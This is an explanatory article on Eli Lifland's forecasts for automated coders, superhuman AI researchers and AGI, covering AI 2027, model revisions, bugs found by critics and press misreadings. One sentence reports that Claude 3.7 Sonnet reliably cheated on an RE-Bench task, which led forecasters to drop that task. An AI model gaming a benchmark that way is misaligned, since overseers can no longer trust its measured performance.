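# Eli Lifland's forecasts for superhuman coders and AGI, from AI 2027 to late 2026

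## What Lifland forecasts and how to read his numbers

Eli Lifland is a forecaster and AI safety researcher who publishes estimates of when AI will be able to take over coding, then AI research, then most other intellectual work. He co-founded the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios and builds quantitative models of AI progress. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, lists him as a co-leader of the forecasting team Samotsvety.

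Lifland's best-known work is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), an April 2025 scenario about how an AI company might automate its own coding early in 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of that year. The lead author was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo and later concentrated on the supporting forecasts, as he recounted in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. According to the scenario's author notes, he ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a platform run by the American think tank RAND.

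Lifland did not expect the scenario's dates. In April 2025 his median for full coding automation, demandingly defined, was 2030. His dates moved later until January 2026 and then earlier. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. These forecasts cover different milestones and use different kinds of statistic, so comparing them directly gives a wrong picture of how far he moved.

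### The milestones

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has too many definitions for anyone to give it a precise date. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) mostly uses narrower milestones instead of the term.

The easiest of the milestones that matter here is the Automated Coder (AC). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines it as an AI good enough that the leading AI company, if forced to choose, would give up its human software engineers rather than its use of AI for coding. The definition used in the model is more exact. An AI is an AC if a present-day AI company with no human coders could run it on 5% of the company's computing power and get the work done as fast as it would with its human coders and no AI. No company is likely to run that comparison. Lifland told AXRP that human coders would still be useful after the milestone, so a company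 could have an AC and still employ them.

In April 2025, Lifland forecast when the superhuman coder (SC) would arrive. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines an SC as an AI that an AI company could use to run 30 agents for each of its human research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. Each agent must, on average, complete the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. These tasks include implementing experiments but not coming up with them or choosing which to run.

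The multipliers raise the human standard that the AI has to meet. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, at first thought they meant that many fast copies of the AI together had to equal one ordinary workforce, which made AC seem the harder target. At a company with 100 coders, an AC has to match those 100 people working without AI, while an SC has to match 3,000 people, each as good as the company's best coder and working at 30 times normal speed. That is 900 times the labour, before counting the difference in skill. In one of the April 2025 forecasts, Lifland's median estimate was that AI would take about seven months to get from human cost and speed to the SC level, with an 80% interval of one month to four years. Because AC is the easier target, a move from 2030 for SC to 2032 for AC is a delay of more than two years.

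A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) adds research taste, which is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Under the December 2025 definition, a SAR must do this as well as the company's human researchers would if each were as good as the best one. It may use 1% of the company's computing power, and it must also qualify as an AC. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues described the milestone more simply as the point when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The earlier *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) also required 30-fold speed and 30-fold numbers of a SAR, as it did of an SC. The later SAR has no such requirement, so it is not necessarily harder to achieve than an SC, though it is by definition harder than an AC.

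Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), the group's working definition of AGI, matches or beats leading human experts in almost every cognitive task. To qualify, a system must be able to fully automate 95% of current US remote jobs, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It must also be able to do any 10% of these jobs at once using half the country's AI-relevant computing power. The forecasting model mainly tracks skill at AI research and converts it only very roughly into general ability, which is a reason to trust its TED-AI dates less than its AC dates.

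Artificial superintelligence (ASI) exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice the margin by which the best humans exceed the median professional. For the equivalent milestone within AI research, the group measures this margin in standard deviations. If the best human researcher is three standard deviations above the median, the AI has to be nine above it.

Three measures of progress recur in the forecasts. Time horizon is the length of the tasks an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. According to the evaluator METR, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms and data, so a better algorithm counts as extra compute. Uplift is how many times faster people work with AI than without it, and it depends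 on the kind of work. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that an SC would speed up writing code about 100-fold but AI software progress as a whole only fivefold, partly because experiments still take time to run.

### Four kinds of number

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026), which Lifland co-wrote, distinguishes four figures that readers had been mixing up.

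The mode is the single most likely year for a milestone, and the median is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that it has happened. The two differ in forecasts of AI milestones because these forecasts are lopsided, since a milestone cannot arrive in the past but might take many decades. In December 2025, Lifland gave AC a 10% chance by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance only by 2085. When the probability is concentrated in the early years like this, the most likely year falls before the median. A forecaster can therefore call 2027 the most likely year and still think the milestone probably won't arrive by the end of that year.

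The third figure comes from running a model once with every parameter at its median. In the fuller method, the forecaster gives each parameter a range, runs the model many times with values drawn at random from those ranges, and takes the median of the resulting dates. A single run is quicker, but its date can differ from that median, sometimes significantly. The forecaster also has to choose one assumption for the run, even when split between several. In one of the April 2025 models, Lifland put 45% on exponential growth in time horizons and 45% on faster-than-exponential growth. With the other parameters at their medians, the model gave a date for an SC of September 2028 under exponential growth and January 2027 under the faster growth.

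An all-things-considered forecast is Lifland's own view, after adjusting the model's output for what he thinks it leaves out. In December 2025, he moved the AC median from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032. The adjustment can make a date later or earlier. In January 2026, his AC date was about a year and a half later than the model's, while his TED-AI date was a year and a half earlier.

### Medians do not add

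Lifland's median for the time between two milestones can differ from the gap between his median dates for them. In the early 2026 AXRP interview, he put his AC median at about 2032 and his TED-AI median at 2035, about three years later, but his median for the time from AC to TED-AI was about 1.25 years. His median date for superintelligence was 2036, about four years after AC, but his median for the time from AC to superintelligence was two years.

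Lifland explained that he is adding two distributions with long tails. As a made-up example, suppose coding automation is 1, 5 or 15 years away, and the next step takes another 0, 1 or 8 years, with the options at each stage equally likely and the two stages independent. The medians are 5 years and 1 year, which sum to 6. But the nine equally likely totals are 1, 2, 5, 6, 9, 13, 15, 16 and 23 years, so the median total is 9. The two milestones' medians are therefore four years apart, although the median wait between them is one year, because a long delay at either stage is enough to make the total long.

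This result depends on the arrival date and the length of the second step being independent. If earlier arrivals always came with shorter second steps, the only possible totals would be 1, 6 and 23 years, and the medians would add up. Lifland does think the two are linked, because if coding automation turns out to need little compute and algorithmic progress, the steps after it probably will too. But the link is weak enough to leave a large discrepancy in his own figures, so anyone who reads his median dates as a schedule will think he expects a slower takeoff than he does.

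### The press coverage of January 2026

When the group released its new model, several newspapers reported that the *AI 2027* forecast had moved later. It had, but much of the coverage measured the change by comparing different kinds of numbers. The AI Futures Project says that the Guardian, the Independent, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post all compared the old modal year, 2027, with the new model's output at median parameters. The Post also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new medians.

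The same four papers mistook the date on the model's website for Kokotajlo's view. The site's default setting used Lifland's parameters, and Lifland expected later dates than Kokotajlo did. The apparent change of mind therefore came from comparing the most likely year in a scenario Kokotajlo led with the result of a single model run using Lifland's settings.

In April 2025, Lifland's 80% interval for the arrival of a superhuman coder ran from 2026 to beyond 2050. The Guardian, the Daily Mirror and the magazine Inc also implied that the authors had been confident of 2027, which such a wide interval does not support.

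Comparing the same statistic over time gives a smaller change. Kokotajlo's median year for AGI moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. The modes, or most likely years, moved less, and Lifland told AXRP that his and Kokotajlo's were still around 2028 or 2029.

The group accepted some of the blame. In its correction, it called the comparison of mode with model run wrong "but tricky", because it had not reported its new mode or its old medians very prominently. The website stated whose parameters it was showing, but the group has since switched the default to Kokotajlo's. The old medians were public from the start in the supplementary forecast, and in April 2025 a critic in *comments on ai 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that they fell later than the year in the title. The reply was that the forecasters' modal year for an SC was roughly 2027. The scenario's front page had no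 note making this distinction until 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication. Readers who never opened the supplement had little reason to doubt that 2027 was the forecasters' central estimate.

### His medians before *AI 2027*

Before the revisions of 2025 and 2026, Lifland's forecast had moved much further in the other direction, from a median of 2060 in 2021. His view in 2021 roughly matched that of the writer and grantmaker Holden Karnofsky, who gave a bit more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Lifland also discounted short timelines in general because he thought people who go into AI and AI safety are biased or selected towards them.

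By July 2022 he had moved his forecast to 2050. He wrote that he and other forecasters had badly underestimated language models' progress on two benchmarks, MATH (competition mathematics) and MMLU (exam questions from many subjects). In January 2024 he gave 2038 in a survey at a scenario workshop. He no longer remembers exactly why, but thinks he was probably responding to faster progress than he had expected, such as GPT-4, and perhaps to further thought about an earlier revision by the researcher Ajeya Cotra.

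By mid-2024 his forecast was 2035. He has also forgotten the reasons for this change, except that it came at least partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines. By his own earlier standard that is weak evidence, because in 2021 he had treated such people's short timelines as a product of selection. He had better reasons for moving to 2032 in December 2024. Early versions of his timelines model gave shorter timelines than he expected, and AI systems scored higher than he expected on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks.

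Lifland assembled this series himself in January 2026, and it combines forecasts of different milestones. The 2021 forecast was for transformative AI, which usually means AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's; TED-AI was not defined as a milestone until years later. Where he had recorded only a year, he plotted the forecast at the middle of that year, so differences of a few months are not meaningful. These problems could not account for the 28-year fall in the median, which cut the expected wait from about four decades to under eight years. But they make the individual steps hard to interpret, especially the two in 2024 whose causes he can only partly recall.

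## Why his April 2025 median was later than his model's

In April 2025, Lifland's median for the arrival of a superhuman coder (SC) was 2030. The two variants of the timelines model he had built with Nikola Jurkovic gave earlier medians of August 2027 and December 2028.

### Extending the time-horizon trend

The simpler variant extends METR's trend in time horizons until AI can handle tasks as long as those a superhuman coder (SC) must handle. Lifland and Jurkovic started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success. Lifland's median for the horizon an SC would need was 10 years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years, counting a year as 2,000 working hours.

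Lifland guessed that an SC would have to manage projects that take the best engineers about six months. He raised this to ten years because METR's tasks are easier than real work, especially in how much feedback they provide, and because the people METR timed were competent but not the best, and were new to the code. On real problems in METR's own code, such people took 5 to 18 times longer than the code's regular maintainers.

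Getting from 15 minutes to 20,000 hours takes just over 16 doublings. METR had found a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025, but about three and a half months from 2024 onwards, based on few data points. Lifland and Jurkovic's median was 4.5 months, which makes 16 doublings take about six years. They added four months for making the AI 30 times faster and cheaper, and subtracted about one month because companies have better AIs internally than they have released. That puts a superhuman coder in mid-2031, later than Lifland's own median. The model's earlier dates therefore depend on progress speeding up, which the model allows in two ways.

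### Exponential and superexponential growth

Under exponential growth, every doubling of the time horizon takes the same amount of time. Under superexponential growth, each doubling is quicker than the one before, and under subexponential growth, each is slower. Lifland gave exponential growth a 45% probability, superexponential 45% and subexponential 10%. He told AXRP that he thought growth should probably be superexponential, but he saw little empirical support for it and many people disagreed, so he gave it and exponential growth similar weight.

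In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 90% as long as the last. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. Together, n doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) months, or 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ). As n grows, the total approaches 45 months but never exceeds it. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into the 45 months after March 2025, and the time horizon becomes infinite in December 2028.

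The table applies these rules to Lifland's median requirement and to the two ends of his interval, before any speedup from AI-assisted research.

| Growth in time horizon | Weight | Years to reach 1 month | Years to reach 10 years | Years to reach 1,200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superexponential | 45% | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Exponential | 45% | 3.5 | 6.1 | 8.7 |
| Subexponential | 10% | 5.4 | 14.0 | 30.5 |

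Raising the time horizon required for a superhuman coder (SC) from 10 years to 1,200 years delays the forecast by more than two and a half years under exponential growth, but by only about four months under superexponential growth. Someone who assumes superexponential growth can have almost no idea what horizon an SC needs and still get a date before 2029.

Lifland and Jurkovic argued for superexponential growth in AI's time horizon because a person who can do a one-month task needs few new skills to do a two-month one, whereas going from one day to two is a bigger step. Lifland also argued later, on AXRP, that AI should at some point be better than the best human at practically every task, however long, which would make its time horizon infinite. An exponential curve never becomes infinite, so the growth would have to be superexponential eventually.

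This depends on how one measures the horizon. Daniel Filan pointed out on AXRP that METR bases its task lengths on the times of people who succeeded, so an AI could outperform most humans on a hard task and still fail it too often to be credited with that length. The April 2025 supplement includes a similar caveat in a footnote, that if AI's success rate keeps falling as tasks get longer, its horizon stays finite. Even if the horizon must eventually become infinite, that does not settle whether it happens in 2028 or 2050.

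The 10% reduction largely determines the date, and Lifland told AXRP that he had chosen it crudely because it seemed roughly reasonable. The April model included no uncertainty range for that figure. With a 5% reduction, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months, in September 2032. Filan suggested that someone with different intuitions could fit the past data just as well and get an infinite horizon in 2045. Lifland answered that this dependence on intuition is unavoidable until people agree on a trend to extrapolate.

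### From RE-Bench to real work

Lifland put significantly more weight on the other variant, benchmarks and gaps. It starts with RE-Bench, the benchmark of AI research engineering tasks. He and Jurkovic used five of its seven tasks, leaving out one where a model could succeed by luck and another where Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated. They set saturation at a score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human would get in eight hours per task. The best AI score was about 0.6, just below the 0.66 that the median human scored in eight hours.

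An S-shaped curve fitted to the record scores reached 1.5 in 2026. Lifland allowed for a much later date, with an 80% interval from September 2025 to January 2031.

An AI that saturates RE-Bench would still be far from an SC, because the benchmark's tasks are short, self-contained and automatically scored. Lifland and Jurkovic listed what such an AI would still lack, as steps of increasing difficulty, and estimated how long each would take at the 2024 pace of progress. Forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, also estimated the time for each step. The table gives everyone's medians in months.

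| What the AI still has to manage | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Codebases of 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The exact projects that AI companies pursue | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| 30 times the speed and numbers | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
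| Anything not listed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The sums are only a rough guide, because adding medians does not generally give the median of the total. This variant counts the remaining difficulties separately, so it requires a time horizon of only about a month, while the other requires ten years. Lifland preferred it because he thought modeling the gaps explicitly was more useful than raising the required time horizon to account for them all. But most of the estimates are guesses, since he and Jurkovic had decent data on time horizons and costs and much less on the other steps.

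### The speedup from AI-assisted research

Both variants also assume that AI speeds up the research that improves it. Lifland's median estimate was that an SC would make software progress 8.5 times as fast, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 40. The *Takeoff Forecast*, published alongside his forecast, used a lower figure of five times. He and Jurkovic attributed half of AI progress to software and half to growing computing power. If only software progress speeds up, by 8.5 times, overall progress is 4.75 times as fast.

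Part of this speedup happens before the SC arrives. In the simulation, the pace of progress rises exponentially from its starting rate to the SC's rate as AI approaches the SC, so work that would take 100 months at the starting pace takes about 51. By a rough calculation with Lifland's medians, this moves the time-horizon variant's date from mid-2031 to spring 2028 if horizons grow exponentially, and from mid-2028 to late 2026 if they grow superexponentially. The variant's published median, August 2027, lies between the two accelerated dates. Lifland later concluded that the speedup before the SC was too large in the April model.

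### Which model date is which

Lifland revised both variants on 7 May 2025, about a month after publication, so there are four sets of results.

| Version | Variant | Median for SC | 80% interval | Most likely year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Time horizon | August 2027 | October 2025 to 2039 | 2026 |
| April 2025 | Benchmarks and gaps | December 2028 | December 2025 to after 2050 | 2027 |
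| May 2025 | Time horizon | February 2029 | April 2026 to 2052 | 2027 |
| May 2025 | Benchmarks and gaps | March 2030 | February 2026 to 2095 | 2027 or 2028 |

The supplement's table mislabels the April and May 2025 versions as "Apr 2027" and "May 2027". In January 2026, the AI Futures Project wrote that the model's medians had been 2027 and 2028, which are the two April results to the nearest year. Lifland's August 2026 figure of December 2028 is the April result for benchmarks and gaps alone.

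### Why Lifland chose a later date

Lifland's own SC median of 2030 also dates from April, before the revision. He got his AGI median of 2031 by adding a year to it. If 2030 means mid-2030, his SC median was about a year and a half later than the benchmarks-and-gaps median and almost three years later than the time-horizon median.

In the January 2026 account, he said he had given some weight to the possibility that the model used a poor framework or missed factors. Allowing for such errors moved his median later because the model's dates were less than four years away, which left much more room for an SC to arrive later than sooner. He had also given some weight to other heuristics and alternative models, which generally pointed to later dates. He did not name them or say how much each contributed to the year-and-a-half gap.

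That makes the discount hard to check. If the missing factors are unknown, a forecaster can choose whatever adjustment gives a date that feels right. But Lifland's suspicion that the model was too optimistic could be tested, because if he was right, fixing the model should make its dates later. The May 2025 fixes moved the median 15 months later for benchmarks and gaps and 18 months later for the time-horizon variant. The corrected benchmarks-and-gaps median, March 2030, was within a few months of Lifland's own. Peter Johnson, an outside commenter, had suggested or inspired all of the changes, which makes it less likely that Lifland was tuning the model to match his view. The corrections are evidence that the model had been badly built, but they don't show that 2030 was right.

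In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, Lifland compared his 2030 median with the model's December 2028 median and wrote that "the former looks more right". He was glad to have followed his instinct. He still wanted to set his forecasts later than the new model's to allow for unknown errors, but by less than before, because he and his colleagues had tested the new model much more thoroughly.

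No SC had arrived by then, so he was judging two old forecasts by his current expectations, which soon changed. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. That milestone doesn't require an SC's speed and numbers, but Lifland estimated in April 2025 that those would take only about seven months more, even at the 2024 pace. If the November forecast is right, an SC will probably arrive well before 2030, and the model's December 2028 may be closer than his own date. Even the actual date will be weak evidence about whether the discount was justified, because both forecasts had such wide intervals that an SC in 2029, for example, would be unsurprising under either. Many such adjustments would be needed to tell whether Lifland is good at making them.

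### Kokotajlo, Jurkovic and FutureSearch

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Kokotajlo's had been 2027 until that February, and he said the benchmarks-and-gaps argument was the main reason for the change. The same work moved Lifland's median earlier, from 2032 to 2031, so the gap between them narrowed from five years to three.

Soon after the scenario came out, Kokotajlo said on the Lawfare podcast that his 50% mark for an SC was early 2028 and that Lifland's was different but "not that different" (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025, *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report*). That is fair given how wide Lifland's 80% interval was, but Lifland's median implied a wait of about five years, compared with about three for Kokotajlo's. Lifland said superhuman AI could come within three or five years, or perhaps ten or twenty.

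Jurkovic's SC median was 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2040. He thought an SC would need a horizon of only about six weeks on METR's tasks, while Lifland said ten years. The people METR timed had a horizon of only about 90 minutes themselves, so Jurkovic reasoned that AI might outperform humans at much coding work long before its measured horizon reached years. He also adjusted less than Lifland for what the model left out, moving his median only from 2027 to 2028.

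FutureSearch's median was 2033. Dan Schwarz, one of its forecasters, said they roughly agreed with Lifland and Jurkovic about when AI would saturate RE-Bench but disagreed about what came after. Their biggest disagreement was over work without ready feedback. AI systems learn from human ratings or automatic tests, and if a project takes a person six months, Schwarz found it hard to see how researchers could produce training data or check results much faster than that. He also thought that very large code changes differ in kind from small ones, so a trend in the size of changes is a poor guide to them. FutureSearch expected the price of running a model to fall about tenfold a year, while Lifland and Jurkovic had relied on an estimate of fiftyfold. Schwarz's main candidate for a difficulty missing from the list was getting many agents to communicate and divide work.

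Lifland partly shared the worry about feedback. In his notes on that step, he wrote that progress on easily checked tasks had repeatedly surprised him, but that the real-world effects had been smaller than he would have expected. His 80% interval for the step ran to 45 months, so FutureSearch's estimate of 18 months was well within it.

Almost all of the disagreement between Lifland and FutureSearch was already present in their model medians. FutureSearch's was January 2032, about three years later than Lifland's. FutureSearch then added 22 months for factors outside the model, giving a final median of November 2033. Lifland added a year and a half. Schwarz described FutureSearch's adjustment as about a year, which matches the difference between 2032 and 2033 but not between the exact dates.

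He said he added time because governments might intervene, China might invade Taiwan, and AI companies might stumble or not make an SC their top priority. Lifland and Jurkovic had first said the forecasts assumed no government slowdown and no major supply disruption, but they also said the final figures allowed for geopolitics. FutureSearch clearly counted such delays. It is less clear whether Lifland did, so the gap between 2030 and 2033 may partly reflect different assumptions about what they were forecasting.

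## Why his medians moved later, May 2025 to January 2026

Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July and 2035 in November. The AI Futures Project attributes the July change to corrections to the April model and something Lifland called "downlift", and the November change to early results from a new model. His January 2026 median of January 2035 was hardly a change, because in November he had given only a year.

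AI progress had been a little slower than he expected, but this explains only a small part of why his medians moved later. Most of the change came from revisions to the modeling, especially of how much AI would speed up AI research before it could take over the coding.

### The corrections of May 2025

Peter Johnson's comments led Lifland to make seven changes to the April model. Lifland and Jurkovic's supplement gives each change's effect, in months, on the median date for a superhuman coder (SC). A minus sign means an earlier date.

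| Change | Time-horizon variant | Benchmarks and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to research | 13 | 8 |
| Superexponential growth more likely at longer horizons | 5 | −1 |
| Uncertainty about software's share of AI progress | 3 | 2 |
| Software's starting share raised from 50% to 55% | −1 | 3 |
| New forecast of growth in research staff | 0 | 4 |
| New forecast of growth in computing power | 0 | 2 |
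| Uncertainty about how quickly doublings shorten | 1 | 1 |

Lifland estimated each effect from 5,000 simulated runs, so the figures are accurate only to within a month or two and don't add up exactly to the total delays of 18 and 15 months.

The largest correction concerned diminishing returns. Researchers tend to find the easier improvements first, so the same effort produces less progress over time. The April model assumed instead that if AI made a company's researchers twice as productive and kept them at that level, software progress would go twice as fast for good.

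The May version assumed that each doubling of accumulated research brings the same amount of progress. For example, a field whose accumulated research doubles every year progresses at a constant rate, say one unit a year. If AI then doubles the field's research effort once, and effort keeps growing at its old rate, accumulated research after t years is 2 × 2ᵗ − 1 times what it was at the start, so total progress is log₂(2 × 2ᵗ − 1) units.

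| Years since AI doubled research effort | Progress without AI | Progress under the April assumption | Progress with diminishing returns | Current rate, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.33 times |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.8 | 1.14 times |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 3.9 | 1.07 times |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 6.0 | 1.02 times |

The rate of progress doubles at first, then falls back towards its old level. The extra effort eventually puts the field one year ahead of where it would have been, whereas under the April assumption it gains another year every year. Progress stays well above its old rate only if AI keeps making researchers more productive. Lifland expects that it will, so the correction delays a superhuman coder without ruling out an acceleration.

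### titotal's critique

In June 2025 titotal, a physicist and blogger, published a long critique of the timelines model. Lifland replied briefly at the time, and the AI Futures Project answered in full in December in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

titotal's most damaging test was to run the model backwards and compare its results with the past. In earlier years, the model's multiplier for AI's effect on research fell below 1, as if AI had been slowing research down. The forecasters themselves thought AI had helped slightly.

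The cause was a bug in how the code calculated the multiplier for AI's effect on the speed of software research. The multiplier was meant to rise from 1.1 in early 2025 to 8.5 at the arrival of a superhuman coder. For the halfway point, the code took the geometric mean, √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.1. Lifland had intended to average only the part above 1, which is the actual speedup, giving 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.9. The published model therefore had AI roughly tripling the speed of software research at the halfway point, when he meant it to less than double the speed.

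Fixing the bug moved the time-horizon variant's median nine months later. That fix, Johnson's corrections and a few of the group's own together moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group paid Johnson and titotal $500 each.

The group also accepted that the RE-Bench part of the other variant served little purpose. titotal had noticed that the code never used the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, only dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. The group apologised as well for a widely shared graph of time horizons, which readers could easily mistake for the model's output. The graph came from a simpler formula, which the group had also coded wrongly.

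Lifland kept his position on superexponential growth despite titotal's criticisms. titotal had fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to AI's past time horizons, and they matched the data about equally well. On one curve, the time horizon became infinite by 2030, while on the other it had reached only a few months by then. titotal also pointed out that the April formula reaches infinity on the same date whether the time horizon starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds.

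Lifland answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because he ties the speed of doubling to how capable AI already is. That answers the nanosecond case but doesn't help in choosing between titotal's two curves, and Lifland agreed that the past data were weak evidence either way. He relied on conceptual arguments, and by December he thought he should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%.

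One of those arguments concerns whether an AI's time horizon could be infinite, given that success rates might keep falling as tasks get longer. Lifland imagined human coders working 100 times faster than normal, who could make 100 attempts in the time allowed for a task. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, and the coders could tell when they had succeeded, they would succeed about 87% of the time. A superintelligence should do better still. But the argument requires the chance per attempt to stay at 2% or higher for tasks of any length, and Lifland still thought a finite horizon was possible.

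He also tried to check how quickly the doublings should get easier. He estimated how hard it would be to move between various task lengths, then worked out what his answers implied for the formula. Comparing a move from one to four hours with a move from one to four weeks implied that each doubling needs 93% as much progress as the last. Comparing the move from one to four weeks with a move from one to four years implied about 70%. He chose 92% for the new model, partly because 70% fitted the past badly. Working out the implications afterwards made it harder for him to steer towards a preferred date, but his estimates were still his own intuitions about coding.

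### Whether such models are worth having

titotal's broader objection was that people should not base life decisions on a model that has neither strong theoretical support nor a record of matching data. He recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty, and declined to offer a model of his own because he thought precise yearly forecasts would only make people overconfident.

Lifland replied that people can't avoid making decisions that depend on when AGI arrives. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, has to weigh a large upfront cost against benefits spread over decades. Ignoring AGI amounts to assuming it is far away. People who claim "extreme uncertainty" still need to put rough numbers on it before they can use it to decide what to do. Spreading the probability evenly over the next thousand years would justify very different plans from giving some weight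 to AI company staff who expect AGI soon.

This supports estimating probabilities more strongly than it supports using a complicated model to do so. A person can guess at a distribution directly, and fixing this model moved its median by more than two years. Lifland answered that his explicit models still seemed far better to him than his earlier, more intuitive forecasts, and that publishing a model lets other people find its faults. Johnson and titotal had found faults in his, but readers who relied on the original dates in the meantime were using results distorted by a bug.

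### The developer trial

Lifland did not explain what he meant by "downlift" in July 2025, but he was almost certainly referring to a trial that METR published that month. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers to do 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

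The result mattered to Lifland's forecast because the April model assumed that AI was already speeding up research and would soon speed it up much more. It also cast doubt on people's own estimates of such speedups, a common kind of evidence. In December, the AI Futures Project cited the trial's finding that people overestimate AI's help alongside a survey in which Anthropic researchers claimed productivity gains of more than 100%.

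The trial is poor evidence about what later AI would do for an AI company, because it was small and tested early 2025 tools on people who had little to gain from help with familiar code. Lifland did not say how much of his two-year move in July came from the trial and how much from the model corrections.

### The December 2025 model

The AI Futures Model replaced both April variants. It follows three things that affect each other: coding, research taste and software efficiency.

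For coding, the model extends METR's time-horizon trend until it reaches the level the forecaster thinks an Automated Coder (AC) needs. It measures progress in effective compute rather than in years, so horizons grow more slowly if growth in a company's computing power or staff slows. AI that codes faster lets researchers set up more experiments, but they still need computing power to run them, so beyond a certain point better coding adds little to progress.

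AI's research taste also improves with effective compute. In the model, AI replaces the researchers whose taste is worse than its own, starting with the weakest. The company's average taste improves slowly at first, then faster as AI overtakes the better researchers.

Research effort (E) is taste multiplied by the rate of experiments. It raises software efficiency (S), which is how much capability a company gets from a given amount of computing power. S grows at a rate proportional to E / S^β, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is above zero, a company needs more and more effort to keep S growing at the same rate, the same kind of diminishing return as in the illustration above. Higher efficiency adds to effective compute, which improves the AI's coding and taste, and the loop starts again.

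With every parameter at Lifland's median, the new model predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031. That is about three years later than the April time-horizon variant predicted under exponential growth, and five years later than it predicted under superexponential growth. The group broke down the five-year difference because the new model's median settings also assume superexponential growth.

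| Reason for the later date | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less speedup from AI-assisted research before an SC | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower expected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments now limited by computing power | 1 year |

The two-year item combines diminishing returns with lower estimates of how much AI helps along the way. The bug that titotal found accounts for about half of the change in those estimates. The rest is because the old method would have been too optimistic even without the bug. The comparison starts from the original April model, so it includes the effect of correcting errors that Johnson and titotal had found months earlier.

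Only about 0.6 of the five years came from time horizons at 80% success growing more slowly than Lifland had predicted. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 26 minutes, up from 15 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February. That implies a doubling time of about seven months, compared with his April estimate of 4.5 months. By early December his estimate was 5.5 to 6 months. Even 0.6 years may be too high, since it leaves out Claude Opus 4.5's strong result at 50% success.

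The new model is more complicated than the old one, which titotal had already thought too complicated for so few data points. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) cuts the new model's 33 parameters to eight and makes deliberately conservative assumptions. Its median for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032. The simpler model is based on the AI Futures Model, so it is not independent confirmation, but it shows that a date in the early 2030s doesn't require all 33 parameters.

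### From the model's dates to Lifland's

In January 2026 Lifland's median for an AC was mid-2032, about a year and a half later than the model's. He still expected undiscovered mistakes, though fewer than in April. He also worried that training data might run short. The model assumes that data improves in step with algorithms, and he thought modeling data separately would probably make the AC forecast a little later, especially if companies can't rely fully on AI-generated data.

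Lifland moved the model's median for TED-AI, the group's working definition of AGI, a year and a half earlier, to January 2035. The model's median was therefore around mid-2036, more than five years after its median for an AC. Lifland's medians for the two milestones were only two and a half years apart.

He thought the model underestimated how fast progress would be after an AC because it left out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. These take longer to speed up than software, but he thought a year might be enough for them to matter. Companies with vast amounts of AI labour could also switch to research that needs fewer experiments. For these reasons he put the chance of getting from an AC to superintelligence within three years at 60%, compared with the model's 43%. His estimate for one year was only slightly higher than the model's, at 30% compared with 26%.

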